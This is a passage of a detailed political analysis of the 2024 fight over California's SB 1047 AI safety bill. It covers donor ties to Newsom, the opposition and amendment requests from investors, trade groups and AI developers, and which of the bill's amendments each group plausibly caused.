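In 2020, Netflix paid Axiom $87,500 in one quarter and $52,500 in the next for work on taxes, and a committee of creditors of the bankrupt utility PG&E paid it $20,000 a month. At those rates, six months of lobbying would have cost roughly $105,000 to $175,000, a trivial amount for a16z, which managed tens of billions of dollars. A small payment in a16z's reports would therefore be weak evidence that the lobbying didn't matter.

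Hiring Axiom did not guarantee success or Kinney's personal involvement. Netflix did not get the tax credit it wanted, although people familiar with the proposal told the Los Angeles Times that it had come from Newsom's office, with Kinney's involvement. Kinney's colleagues did most of the work in the PG&E case. Axiom said he kept his advice to Newsom separate from the firm's clients and earned money only from his own clients.

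Kinney's history gave some reason to doubt that a private firewall would be enough. The FPPC had fined him in 2013 for failing to register properly as a lobbyist and to disclose his activities. After the dinner, Newsom's office barred paid consultants to his campaigns or the state Democratic Party from lobbying the administration. The rule did not cover Kinney, who had just stopped working for the party and advised Newsom for free. These events happened at least three years before SB 1047. They would explain why a16z might want to hire Kinney, but they are not evidence of what he did for the firm.

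### Conway, Hoffman and Tan

The French Laundry dinner also fueled a campaign to recall Newsom, who survived the vote in 2021. The Los Angeles Times reported that Ron Conway, a San Francisco startup investor, was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's defense. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Conway gave $200,000 and also helped organize the industry against the recall.

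California limits donations to a governor's ordinary election campaigns but not to his defense against a recall, so wealthy supporters can give far more to help him fight one. Conway's gift was a small part of the tens of millions of dollars the anti-recall campaign raised. His help in recruiting other donors may have been worth more.

Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener, according to White and Korte. Transformer described him as also close to Pelosi and listed his stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. These investments do not fully explain his position, because OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic came to support it after Wiener amended it. Alexander, who blamed Conway more than most for the veto, admitted he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

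White and Korte named Conway among the investors who fought the bill, so his opposition is well established. It is less clear what he did. Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard", and Alexander that he "apparently" lobbied, but neither described a particular call or meeting. Transformer added that Conway had seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career. It quoted no threat and named no witness, so this is best treated as a rumor.

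Capitol Weekly's profile of Conway described him as someone Newsom listens to on technology, but said he doesn't usually go to the Capitol. If Conway did ask for a veto, he probably asked in private. Shortly before vetoing the bill, Newsom told an interviewer that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He did not name any callers and may have been half joking.

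Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that anyone considering a run for president would be afraid to anger donors such as Conway. That account of Newsom's incentives is reasonable, and it would hold even if Conway never mentioned the bill to him, since Newsom could guess what his donors wanted.

There is less evidence about Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor. He praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto, which shows that he approved of the decision but not that he had asked for it. Alexander counted him among the bill's influential opponents and guessed that Newsom probably owed him favors as well.

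Garry Tan, a prominent and combative figure in the feuds among San Francisco's Democrats, asked for a veto in his letter of 26 September and thanked Newsom afterwards. White and Korte mentioned no donation or friendship linking the two, so Tan's influence probably depended more on Y Combinator's network of founders than on any personal tie to Newsom.

### Money and the House letter

Technology money also went to the members of Congress who opposed the bill. According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna had together received more than $4 million from the industry over their careers, including nearly $1 million from Google. Federal law forbids companies to donate directly to candidates, so such totals normally combine donations from employees and political action committees.

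The three had served a combined total of almost 70 years in the House, so the donations average about $60,000 per member per year. Many technology workers live in their districts and would probably donate to them anyway. The largest donor was also an AI developer, so the figures are weak evidence that venture capitalists in particular influenced them.

White and Korte reported that Lofgren personally contacted state legislators before a key vote and urged them to reject the bill. They did not report whether anyone had asked her to.

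The best sign of a connection between a16z and the eight House members is that an a16z partner was the first to publish the members' joint letter to Newsom, according to The Guardian. Someone with a copy must have passed it on, possibly one of the eight offices or another opponent of the bill who had received it from them. This suggests closer contact than the similarity of their arguments does, but receiving a finished letter is a much weaker connection than helping to write it.

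## What the AI developers did

The companies that SB 1047 would have regulated started campaigning against it earlier than the investors did, and more quietly. For months they mostly let trade groups speak for them. Google and Meta wrote to lawmakers in their own names in June 2024, the month of a16z's podcast and YC's letter, while OpenAI waited until late August. Two other developers ended up closer to Wiener's position. Anthropic asked for a long list of changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it.

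### The trade groups

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, three months before the investors' public campaign. It approved of CalCompute but objected that Wiener was regulating developers when he should have targeted "problematic users" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Midha made a similar objection in June.

On 26 March the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every industry, sent the committee a letter on behalf of eight associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. CalChamber (2024) argued that developers would have to answer for misuse they could not foresee, that the shutdown duty would impede open-source releases, and that the certificate under penalty of perjury required impossible certainty. It predicted that developers would move to other states. It also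 argued, as NVCA did to Newsom in September, that the bill would hold back companies whose AI could protect Californians from dangerous models built elsewhere. The investors could have thought of these arguments independently, but others had already made almost all of them.

The associations were right to object to the early clause on models of similar performance, which Wiener dropped in June. They were wrong that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer could not train a model without first determining that it was safe, and could not determine that without training it. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model under a safety protocol.

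No AI developer's name appeared on either letter. Large AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangers, and a trade group let them oppose a bill about testing without having to explain why. CalChamber also sent a copy of its letter to the governor's office, so Newsom's staff had the industry's main objections six months before the veto.

The coalition wrote again on 8 May, this time to the Senate Appropriations Committee, repeating that AI safety was a federal matter. SIIA (2024), the software industry's association and a signatory, published the letter. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, raised its own concerns that month.

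In late August the trade groups joined organizations that spoke for startups, and by then the large companies' campaign was hard to distinguish from the startups'. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists Engine and Context Fund among the signatories of a letter to the governor, alongside the Bay Area Council and the trade association NetChoice.

A joint veto letter published by NetChoice (2024) that month called the bill's harms "theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. That research was about models acting by themselves, so it doesn't address the risk that a person might use a model to help make a weapon, which was the harm the letter had just quoted from the bill.

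### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* that Google and Meta had watched the bill closely for months but mostly let TechNet and Chamber of Progress speak. That changed in June, as the bill kept passing with little resistance.

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation and do little about known risks. The Markup quoted Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. Transformer reported that Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended", which left room to negotiate.

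Meta had more at stake than Google because it gives away the weights of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent a five-page letter on 25 June to Wiener, other key lawmakers and Newsom's staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and wrote that there were no agreed benchmarks yet for the safety tests the bill required. He also warned that startups would suffer if developers stopped publishing models. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing.

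Korte and Gardiner noticed that Sherman's point about startups resembled YC's, which had appeared days earlier. Meta may have taken the point from YC, but its lawyers had little need to, since the trade groups had been warning about open source since March. Meta's formal position was milder than its letter. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis listed the company as having "concerns", while IBM was fully opposed.

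Organizations with much less money at stake shared Meta's worry, so it is hard to dismiss the open-source objection as Meta's self-interest. Mozilla, the model host Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They supported developing AI responsibly but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024).

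Microsoft said the least in public and did little to shape the public argument, though it may have done more in private. The Markup mentioned a lengthy letter from the company to lawmakers but quoted only from Google's and Meta's letters, and found that all three companies said little about protecting whistleblowers. Microsoft also had a large financial interest in OpenAI.

### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, six days after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had amended the bill and a week before the Assembly voted. He sent copies to Newsom, the Senate leader and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement "over the last several months", so the company had been talking to his office long before it announced its opposition.

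Kwon mainly argued that regulation should come from the federal government rather than the states. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, and that the people who understood them worked for the federal government. He argued that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thin. He also thought that uniform federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of China, while a patchwork of state laws would slow it down. In his view, states could still legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, or help build data centers.

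The point about expertise was reasonable. A new board in Sacramento would have struggled to hire people who know how a model might help someone make a pathogen. But the rest of the argument depended on federal action, and Kwon's examples of it were weak. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. As he described them, one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing, and one supported AI education. None would require a developer to test a model or keep a safety plan. He also relied on President Biden's executive order, which a later president could cancel. Republicans had promised to cancel it in the platform they adopted in July.

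Kwon objected to a state regulating these models at all, so no amendment could have satisfied him, and he asked for none. He did not discuss the shutdown duty, the computing threshold or the cost of compliance. He quoted Lofgren to support the prediction that companies would leave, and he cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress as fellow opponents.

Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument", Fortune reported. He conceded Kwon's larger point, telling Bloomberg TV that AI "should be handled at the federal level". But he added that Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology and that he did not expect that to change, according to *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024).

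The next day, two former OpenAI employees replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and had made departing staff choose between giving up the right to criticize it and losing millions of dollars in equity. Kokotajlo had already told the news outlet CalMatters, in the article that The Markup ran, that if SB 1047 had been law, it would have prevented the release in India or led an employee to report it promptly.

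They also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for regulation in testimony to Congress, and that the bill mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to do. They added that OpenAI had predicted a similar exodus over the European Union's AI law, and that it never happened.

OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends. Saunders and Kokotajlo went further than their evidence when they said the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, because a company can mean to keep a promise and still not want a state attorney general to enforce it. But they had identified a weakness in Kwon's letter. He didn't explain why the bill would drive engineers out of California if OpenAI was already doing most of what the bill required.

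### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was the only large developer to publish a detailed plan for rewriting the bill. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, set it out in a letter to Buffy Wicks, the Assembly's appropriations chair, on 23 July. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it wanted. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result (Anthropic, 2024).

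| Part of the July text | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|
| Enforcement before any harm | Only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Count the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it, and let an existing agency raise the thresholds |
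| Fine-tuning | Cover it only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| Perjury | Remove it |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Remove them as duplicates of federal rules |
| Uniform pricing for computing power and models | Remove it as irrelevant to safety |
| Whistleblower protections | Limit them to employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol |
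| Reporting a safety incident | Allow 15 days, not 72 hours |

Dempsey reasoned that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. He thought a state office with no experience building such models would probably make worse mistakes and then enforce them. He wanted the state to let developers write their own plans, make them tell the truth about those plans, and hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

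This was still far from Midha's view of a model as a neutral tool. Dempsey agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist plans an attack on its laptop, because the manufacturer can't stop him. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and Dempsey thought this gave developers a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is strongest for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, as Anthropic does, since people who download an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it.

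Dempsey's plan would also have eased the burden on Anthropic. Liability after the fact deters a company only if it expects to survive and pay, and the damage from a critical harm could exceed what a young company is worth. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill but disagreed with some of the changes it requested.

The legislature made many of those changes in August but left out others. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter. He described the new text as halfway between the old bill and Anthropic's own proposal, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

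Amodei thought it a major improvement that companies would have to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, because nothing stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. He expected the burden on a company like his to be manageable. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that state rules for auditors might distract them from what mattered for safety. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, since in his view they had been slow to see how much burdensome or illogical rules could damage their cause.

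Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks, but unlike Kwon, he did not want to wait for Congress. He believed AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time.

Many accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's, count Anthropic as a supporter of the final bill. That is roughly right, but Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He offered his letter to help Newsom decide, and a governor looking for reasons to hesitate could have found several in it.

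### Musk's endorsement

Musk announced his support for the bill on X on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted, and asked for no changes to it. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate any technology that might endanger the public.

xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner thought the bill would probably affect the company. That makes the endorsement more credible than praise from someone with nothing to lose. Musk had other motives too. He had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with Altman and sued the company twice, and the bill would have bound OpenAI as well. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, also advised xAI on safety, and Astral Codex Ten suspected that he deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision.

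Musk's endorsement was awkward for a16z and YC because they had described the bill as a threat to people who build things, and he was the best-known builder in the industry. He endorsed it too late to influence anything except the final votes and Newsom's decision.

### Whether large companies were behind the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta all publicly opposed SB 1047, and their trade groups had been fighting it since the winter. This is hard to reconcile with Midha's charge of regulatory capture, which implies that large AI companies wanted the bill because it would shut out startups. Wiener said in the spring that the big companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

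The charge also holds only if the bill would have hurt startups more than their large rivals. Suppose a safety protocol, the tests and an outside audit cost a developer $3 million for each model. The bill exempted a startup spending $1.4 million on a training run, which that expense would have ruined. The smallest new model the bill covered cost $100 million to train, so compliance would have added about 3 percent, which a startup able to raise $100 million for one model could probably afford.

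A more serious version of the argument is that the bill could have favored incumbents even if they hadn't plotted for it to do so. Chamber of Progress made part of this argument in March, when it warned that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". This was an odd complaint from a group that had been speaking for some of those incumbents, but the early text was less strict on models built on an existing covered model than on new ones trained from scratch. That gave any company planning a model above the threshold a real incentive to build on an incumbent's model instead of training a rival to it.

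The investors had a stronger argument about open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fears that liability would discourage Meta from publishing more of them. If it did, startups would have to buy access from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Alliance likewise predicted more reliance on proprietary systems. If these critics were right, companies selling access to closed models would have gained customers whether or not they had wanted the bill.

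The investors could also point to the bill's supporters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis in April recorded support from "a host of tech companies". Hendrycks advised xAI and had held about $20 million of equity in an AI company, but gave the equity away after critics called it a conflict of interest. Anthropic already had a safety policy like the one the bill required, and had called the requirement a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It then got many of the changes it wanted and came to favor the bill. Someone suspicious of Anthropic could conclude that it had helped write a rule that would be a small burden for it and a larger one for its competitors.

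Most of this evidence looks weaker on inspection. The technology companies the sponsors later named as supporters, Imbue, Magic and Notion, were not giants. Hendrycks's equity and his work for xAI are reasons to read his arguments carefully, but xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up. Anthropic did not back the early bill, and the changes it requested would mostly have helped small companies. Every new covered model cost more than $100 million, so Anthropic's 10 percent rule would have allowed startups at least as much fine-tuning as the $10 million limit in the final text. For a $500 million model, it would have allowed $50 million. The competitors Anthropic could have hoped to burden, OpenAI, Google and Meta, were all much bigger than startups.

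OpenAI's opposition is the best evidence against the charge. It sold access to closed models, had a safety framework and employed plenty of lawyers, so it had as much to gain as anyone from weaker open-weight competition, yet it still preferred no state law. The opposition from large companies means that Midha was wrong about who wanted the bill. It does not prove that the bill would have left startups unharmed, since a rule can protect incumbents who never asked for it, and the investors' fear about open-weight models remained reasonable.

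a16z, YC, Google and Meta all publicly opposed the bill in June, so it is difficult to credit any one group with the growing opposition in the Assembly. The developers were more willing to negotiate than the investors, but only Anthropic published detailed changes to the bill.

| Organization | When it went public | How | Main argument | Amendments offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Partners by early June, the firm on 19 June | Podcast, website, open letters | Regulate misuse, not models | Objections but no replacement text |
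| YC | By 21 June | Founders' letter, July event, memo | Harm to startups and open source | No detailed proposals by July, according to Wiener |
| NVCA | August | Letters to Wicks and Newsom | Lost investment | None |
| Google | June | Letter to lawmakers and Newsom's administration | Harm to innovation | Open to them ("oppose unless amended") |
| Meta | 25 June | Letter to lawmakers and Newsom's staff | Burden on open-weight models, no agreed tests | None reported |
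| Microsoft | By mid-August | Letter to lawmakers | Not reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | July | Letters to Wicks and Newsom | Punish bad safety plans after a catastrophe | A detailed list |
| OpenAI | 21 August | Letter to Wiener, copied to Newsom | Leave it to the federal government | None |
| xAI (Musk) | 26 August | Post on X | AI endangers the public, so pass the bill | None |

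## How the bill was amended and at whose request

Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 between June and August 2024, while a16z, YC, the trade groups and Anthropic were criticizing it. Many of his amendments addressed complaints the investors had made. But other people often had the same complaints, and some had raised them months earlier, so this overlap is weak evidence that the investors caused the changes.

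An amendment is better evidence of the investors' influence if they publicly asked for it before it appeared, if Wiener or a committee named them as its source, and if nobody else had asked for the same thing. These tests don't account for private conversations, and few amendments could pass all three because much of an industry was objecting at once. They still show which changes are most likely to be the investors' work.

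### Twelve versions in seven months

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the bill as introduced on 7 February, ten amended texts, and the enrolled text of 3 September, which went to the governor. The Senate amended the bill on 20 March, 8, 16 and 30 April, and 16 May. The Assembly amended it on 5 and 20 June, 3 July, and 19 and 22 August.

According to the legislature's official history, Wiener made "author's amendments" on 5 June, before any Assembly committee had heard the bill. The next three versions followed committee votes to pass the bill "as amended", so committee members and their staff had a say in them. The Assembly made the last changes on the floor.

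The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved its changes to the bill on 15 August, but the new text did not appear until 19 August.

The Senate's five amendments did not change the bill's basic design. At least four of them came before a16z's partners began criticizing the bill publicly in May. The table compares the main provisions after that.

| Provision | Senate text, 16 May | 5 June | 20 June | Enrolled text |
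|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, but the state could change the number of operations from 2027 | Same as 20 June |
| Who was responsible for a fine-tuned model | Original developer | Fine-tuner, above 25 percent of the original computing | Fine-tuner, from 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuner, from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million |
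| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Certificate of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| State overseer | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | An existing agency, under a nine-member board |
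| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers. But the enrolled text required audits two years earlier than the June text did, even though a16z had told Wiener that startups would find them burdensome.

### The June changes

Wiener made the biggest change to the bill's scope on 5 June, when he dropped the clause on models of similar performance and added the $100 million cost condition.

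The blogger Zvi compared the two texts clause by clause in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He supported the bill but disliked this change, because the new rule would become looser as computing got cheaper, while the old one would have become stricter as better training methods let developers reach 2024's performance with fewer operations. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost only about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. Zvi still hoped the change would matter little in practice, because he expected the largest models to soon cost far more than $100 million.

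Several groups had asked for a change like this. The trade associations had objected to the performance clause since March, and startup founders and a16z partners were complaining by May. Zvi Mowshowitz blamed "industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims" but did not name a firm. Wiener attributed the change to concern for startups, saying in a statement quoted by MultiState that the bill would leave them "free to innovate without any new burdens."

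YC's letter cannot have caused the change. The $100 million condition was already two weeks old on 21 June, when Politico's newsletter described the letter as YC's first public comment on the bill. a16z's podcast also came after the change, on 19 June, so only earlier complaints by the firm's partners could have had any effect.

Wiener also changed who was responsible for a fine-tuned model. Under the Senate's text, the developer of an open-weight model could have been responsible for anything people later built on it, however much training they added. Under the 5 June text, responsibility passed to anyone who fine-tuned the model using more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Some of the pressure to amend the bill came from its supporters. Zvi, one of them, said he had suggested a similar fix. He also welcomed a change to the bill's test for whether a model made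 a disaster easier to cause, which addressed another of his criticisms.

On 20 June, an amendment replaced the fine-tuning threshold of 25% of the original model's training compute with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the percentage rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^26 operations, ten times the new limit. The fixed threshold therefore helped the developers of very large open-weight models but made well-funded fine-tuners responsible sooner.

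The shutdown duty changed twice in June. The Senate's text required a developer to be able to stop copies on computers under the control of "a person", which could be read to mean anyone. The 5 June text narrowed this and made exceptions for some licenses. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then simplified the definition of a shutdown and excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. To explain the change, they quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the exceptions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

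This is the clearest case of a committee naming the source of a complaint it acted on, here a trade group. Wiener had also promised founders a clarification in late May.

The committee's staff quoted CalChamber again when they removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. CalChamber had complained that developers could not know before training whether a model qualified. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* also criticized the exemption, claiming that it would force developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. But removing it made the bill stricter, because developers of harmless covered models now had to follow the same rules as everyone else. The staff thought it made little sense to exempt some models when the whole bill assumed that very large ones were risky.

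The staff had written their analysis by 17 June. They very probably finished drafting it before the founders' letter circulated, since Politico reported on the letter on 21 June and YC's policy chief, Luther Lowe, said it had come together "in less than 48 hours". The analysis also lists changes that Wiener had promised to keep working on, including a new enforcement scheme, broader whistleblower protections and moving CalCompute to the state's university system. Some of the changes he made in August were therefore already planned before YC said anything in public.

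The 3 July version of the bill was the first that YC's letter could have influenced. It still contained the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and "reasonable assurance", all of which were gone by the end of August.

### The August changes

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the fullest explanation of the August amendments. Calvin was a lawyer at the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. He attributed several changes to "stakeholders" but named no company. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

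#### Perjury and the Frontier Model Division

Wiener replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury with a statement of compliance sent to the Attorney General. CalChamber had objected to the perjury clause in March, YC in June, Anthropic on 23 July and a16z on 2 August. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. That explanation suggests that the campaign's claim about jail, though false, contributed to the change by making the clause more trouble to defend than it was worth.

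The amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. Calvin attributed this to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic had asked Wiener to give the Division's duties to an existing agency. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz complained in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) of the Division's "unchecked discretion" over the thresholds but did not propose replacing it with another agency. The state was also short of money, so the appropriations committee had its own reason to avoid creating a new office.

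The amendments kept the Division's main powers but moved them to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The board above it grew from five members to nine and gained experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

#### The $10 million threshold

Wiener adopted the $10 million figure that Anthropic had proposed for fine-tuning, but not the percentage that went with it. The final definition, quoted in JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, also kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

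The new $10 million condition would have exempted almost nobody in 2024. At an illustrative price of $2 a chip-hour, a fine-tune that reached the computing threshold would have cost about $42 million. The price would have had to fall below about 48 cents a chip-hour for that fine-tune to cost less than $10 million.

The cost condition was more useful as protection against future regulators, who could lower the operations threshold starting in 2027 but could not change the cost condition. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so no regulation could have applied to a startup that fine-tuned a model with less than that. Calvin added that only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so fine-tuning already done by others would not make a startup responsible for a model.

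a16z had complained on 2 August about the missing cost test for fine-tuning, but it did not suggest a figure. Anthropic had suggested the exact one ten days earlier.

#### Reasonable care

The July text required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the August text changed this to taking "reasonable care" to prevent such a risk. The new standard, which courts already use in negligence cases, concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer that tested thoroughly and still missed a danger could more easily defend itself.

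YC and a16z had both called the bill vague. Anthropic made a more precise request, asking that courts consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The August text required this.

#### Enforcement before harm

Calvin explained that the Attorney General could now fine developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a developer spends $139 million on training, then releases the model without running the tests in its own protocol, and no harm results. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of about $14 million. Under the August text, he would have to show that the release had created an imminent threat. He could still ask a court for an injunction, but under ordinary California law he would need to show a threat of irreparable injury.

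Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the August amendments as "significant concessions" to the industry. Crouse (2024) credited Anthropic in her headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic had asked for narrower enforcement in July, and a16z had objected to the fines and court orders in early August. But Wiener had told the privacy committee in June, before either company wrote, that he would restructure enforcement.

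One change does closely match a16z's letter, in which the firm warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General got a court to shut it down or delete it. The August text no longer listed shutdown and deletion as remedies, although a judge could presumably still have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case.

#### Whistleblowers and smaller changes

The amendments made modest changes to the whistleblower protections. They let a developer open its own reporting process to its contractors' workers, so each contractor no longer had to set one up. They also let the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner publish whistleblowers' reports with redactions. Anthropic had wanted to limit the protections to employees, and to reports of false statements or breaches of a protocol, but it got little of that. The investors had said almost nothing about whistleblowers.

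Wiener also removed a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. Calvin attributed this change to "startups and larger companies", the only time he named startups as the source of an amendment. Anthropic had also asked for it.

A few August amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only giving them to the state. The bill had excluded harm from publicly accessible information since June, but the new text narrowed this exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably find. A model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would therefore not be exempt just because the papers were published.

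### Applying the three tests

The table shows the investors' results on the first test in the third column and on the second test in the fourth. The last column lists anyone else known to have asked for the change. "Package" marks changes on subjects Anthropic had raised, where Anthropic is credited only by Wiener's general remark that the August amendments took its concerns into account.

| Change | Text | Had the investors asked? | Source named | Others who had asked |
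|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million condition | 5 June | a16z partners, in general terms | Startups | Trade groups, founders |
| Fine-tuner responsible above a computing threshold | 5 and 20 June | No specific request known | Startups | Zvi; trade groups, in general terms |
| Shutdown limited to derivatives the developer controls | 20 June | Possibly a16z partners | CalChamber | CalChamber, founders |
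| Same limit for covered models themselves | August | a16z | None | None known on the exact point |
| Perjury clause removed | 19 August | YC and a16z | Anthropic (package) | CalChamber, Anthropic |
| Frontier Model Division abolished | 19 August | a16z criticized its powers | Anthropic (package) | Anthropic |
| $10 million for fine-tuning | 19 August | a16z, without a figure | Anthropic (package) | Anthropic, with the figure |
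| "Reasonable care" | 19 August | YC and a16z called the bill vague | Anthropic (package) | Anthropic |
| Fines only for harm or imminent risk | 19 August | a16z objected to the fines | Anthropic (package) | Anthropic |
| Whistleblower terms for contractors | 19 August | No request known | Anthropic (package) | Anthropic, for narrower protections |
| Uniform pricing removed | 19 August | No request known | Startups and larger companies | Anthropic |
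| Safety documents exempt from public records requests | August | a16z | None | None known |

No change passes all three tests for the investors. The closest are two small corrections a16z had requested in its August letter, one to the wording of the shutdown limit and one to the public records rules.

On both points, a16z may well have shown the drafters something they had missed. But Wiener had always said the shutdown duty covered only the developer's own copies, so that correction did not change his position. Neither correction addressed the firm's main objections.

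The third test is probably too strict for the perjury clause. If four organizations ask for the same change, each may have contributed, because a legislator might ignore one complaint but not four. YC also made the issue much more prominent by telling founders they could go to jail. It's reasonable to give the investors part of the credit for the clause's removal, although Anthropic's request might have been enough without them.

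### Anthropic's wording and public pressure

On 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal. He also wrote that his commitment to avoid covering startups by accident had "already motivated several substantive amendments", including the $100 million condition. Wiener had an interest in making both claims, since they made his opponents look unhelpful and him responsive.

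The available evidence suggests that the investors helped determine which problems Wiener worked on, but that other people determined how he solved them. He could learn what startups feared from founders at his roundtable, the trade groups' letters or a16z partners' posts, without anyone sending him new wording. He thanked a16z for "many of the substantive points" it had raised, but he didn't say which, and the thanks may have been mere courtesy.

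Anthropic had much more influence on the text. It got four of the nine changes it requested in July more or less as it wanted. The amended bill dropped the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and uniform pricing, and it gave the safety protocol a new role in judging reasonable care. Anthropic got part of what it wanted on enforcement, fine-tuning and whistleblowers. Wiener rejected the other two changes, so cloud companies still had to check their customers and developers still had only 72 hours to report an incident. This fits Amodei's description of the result as halfway between the old bill and his company's proposal.

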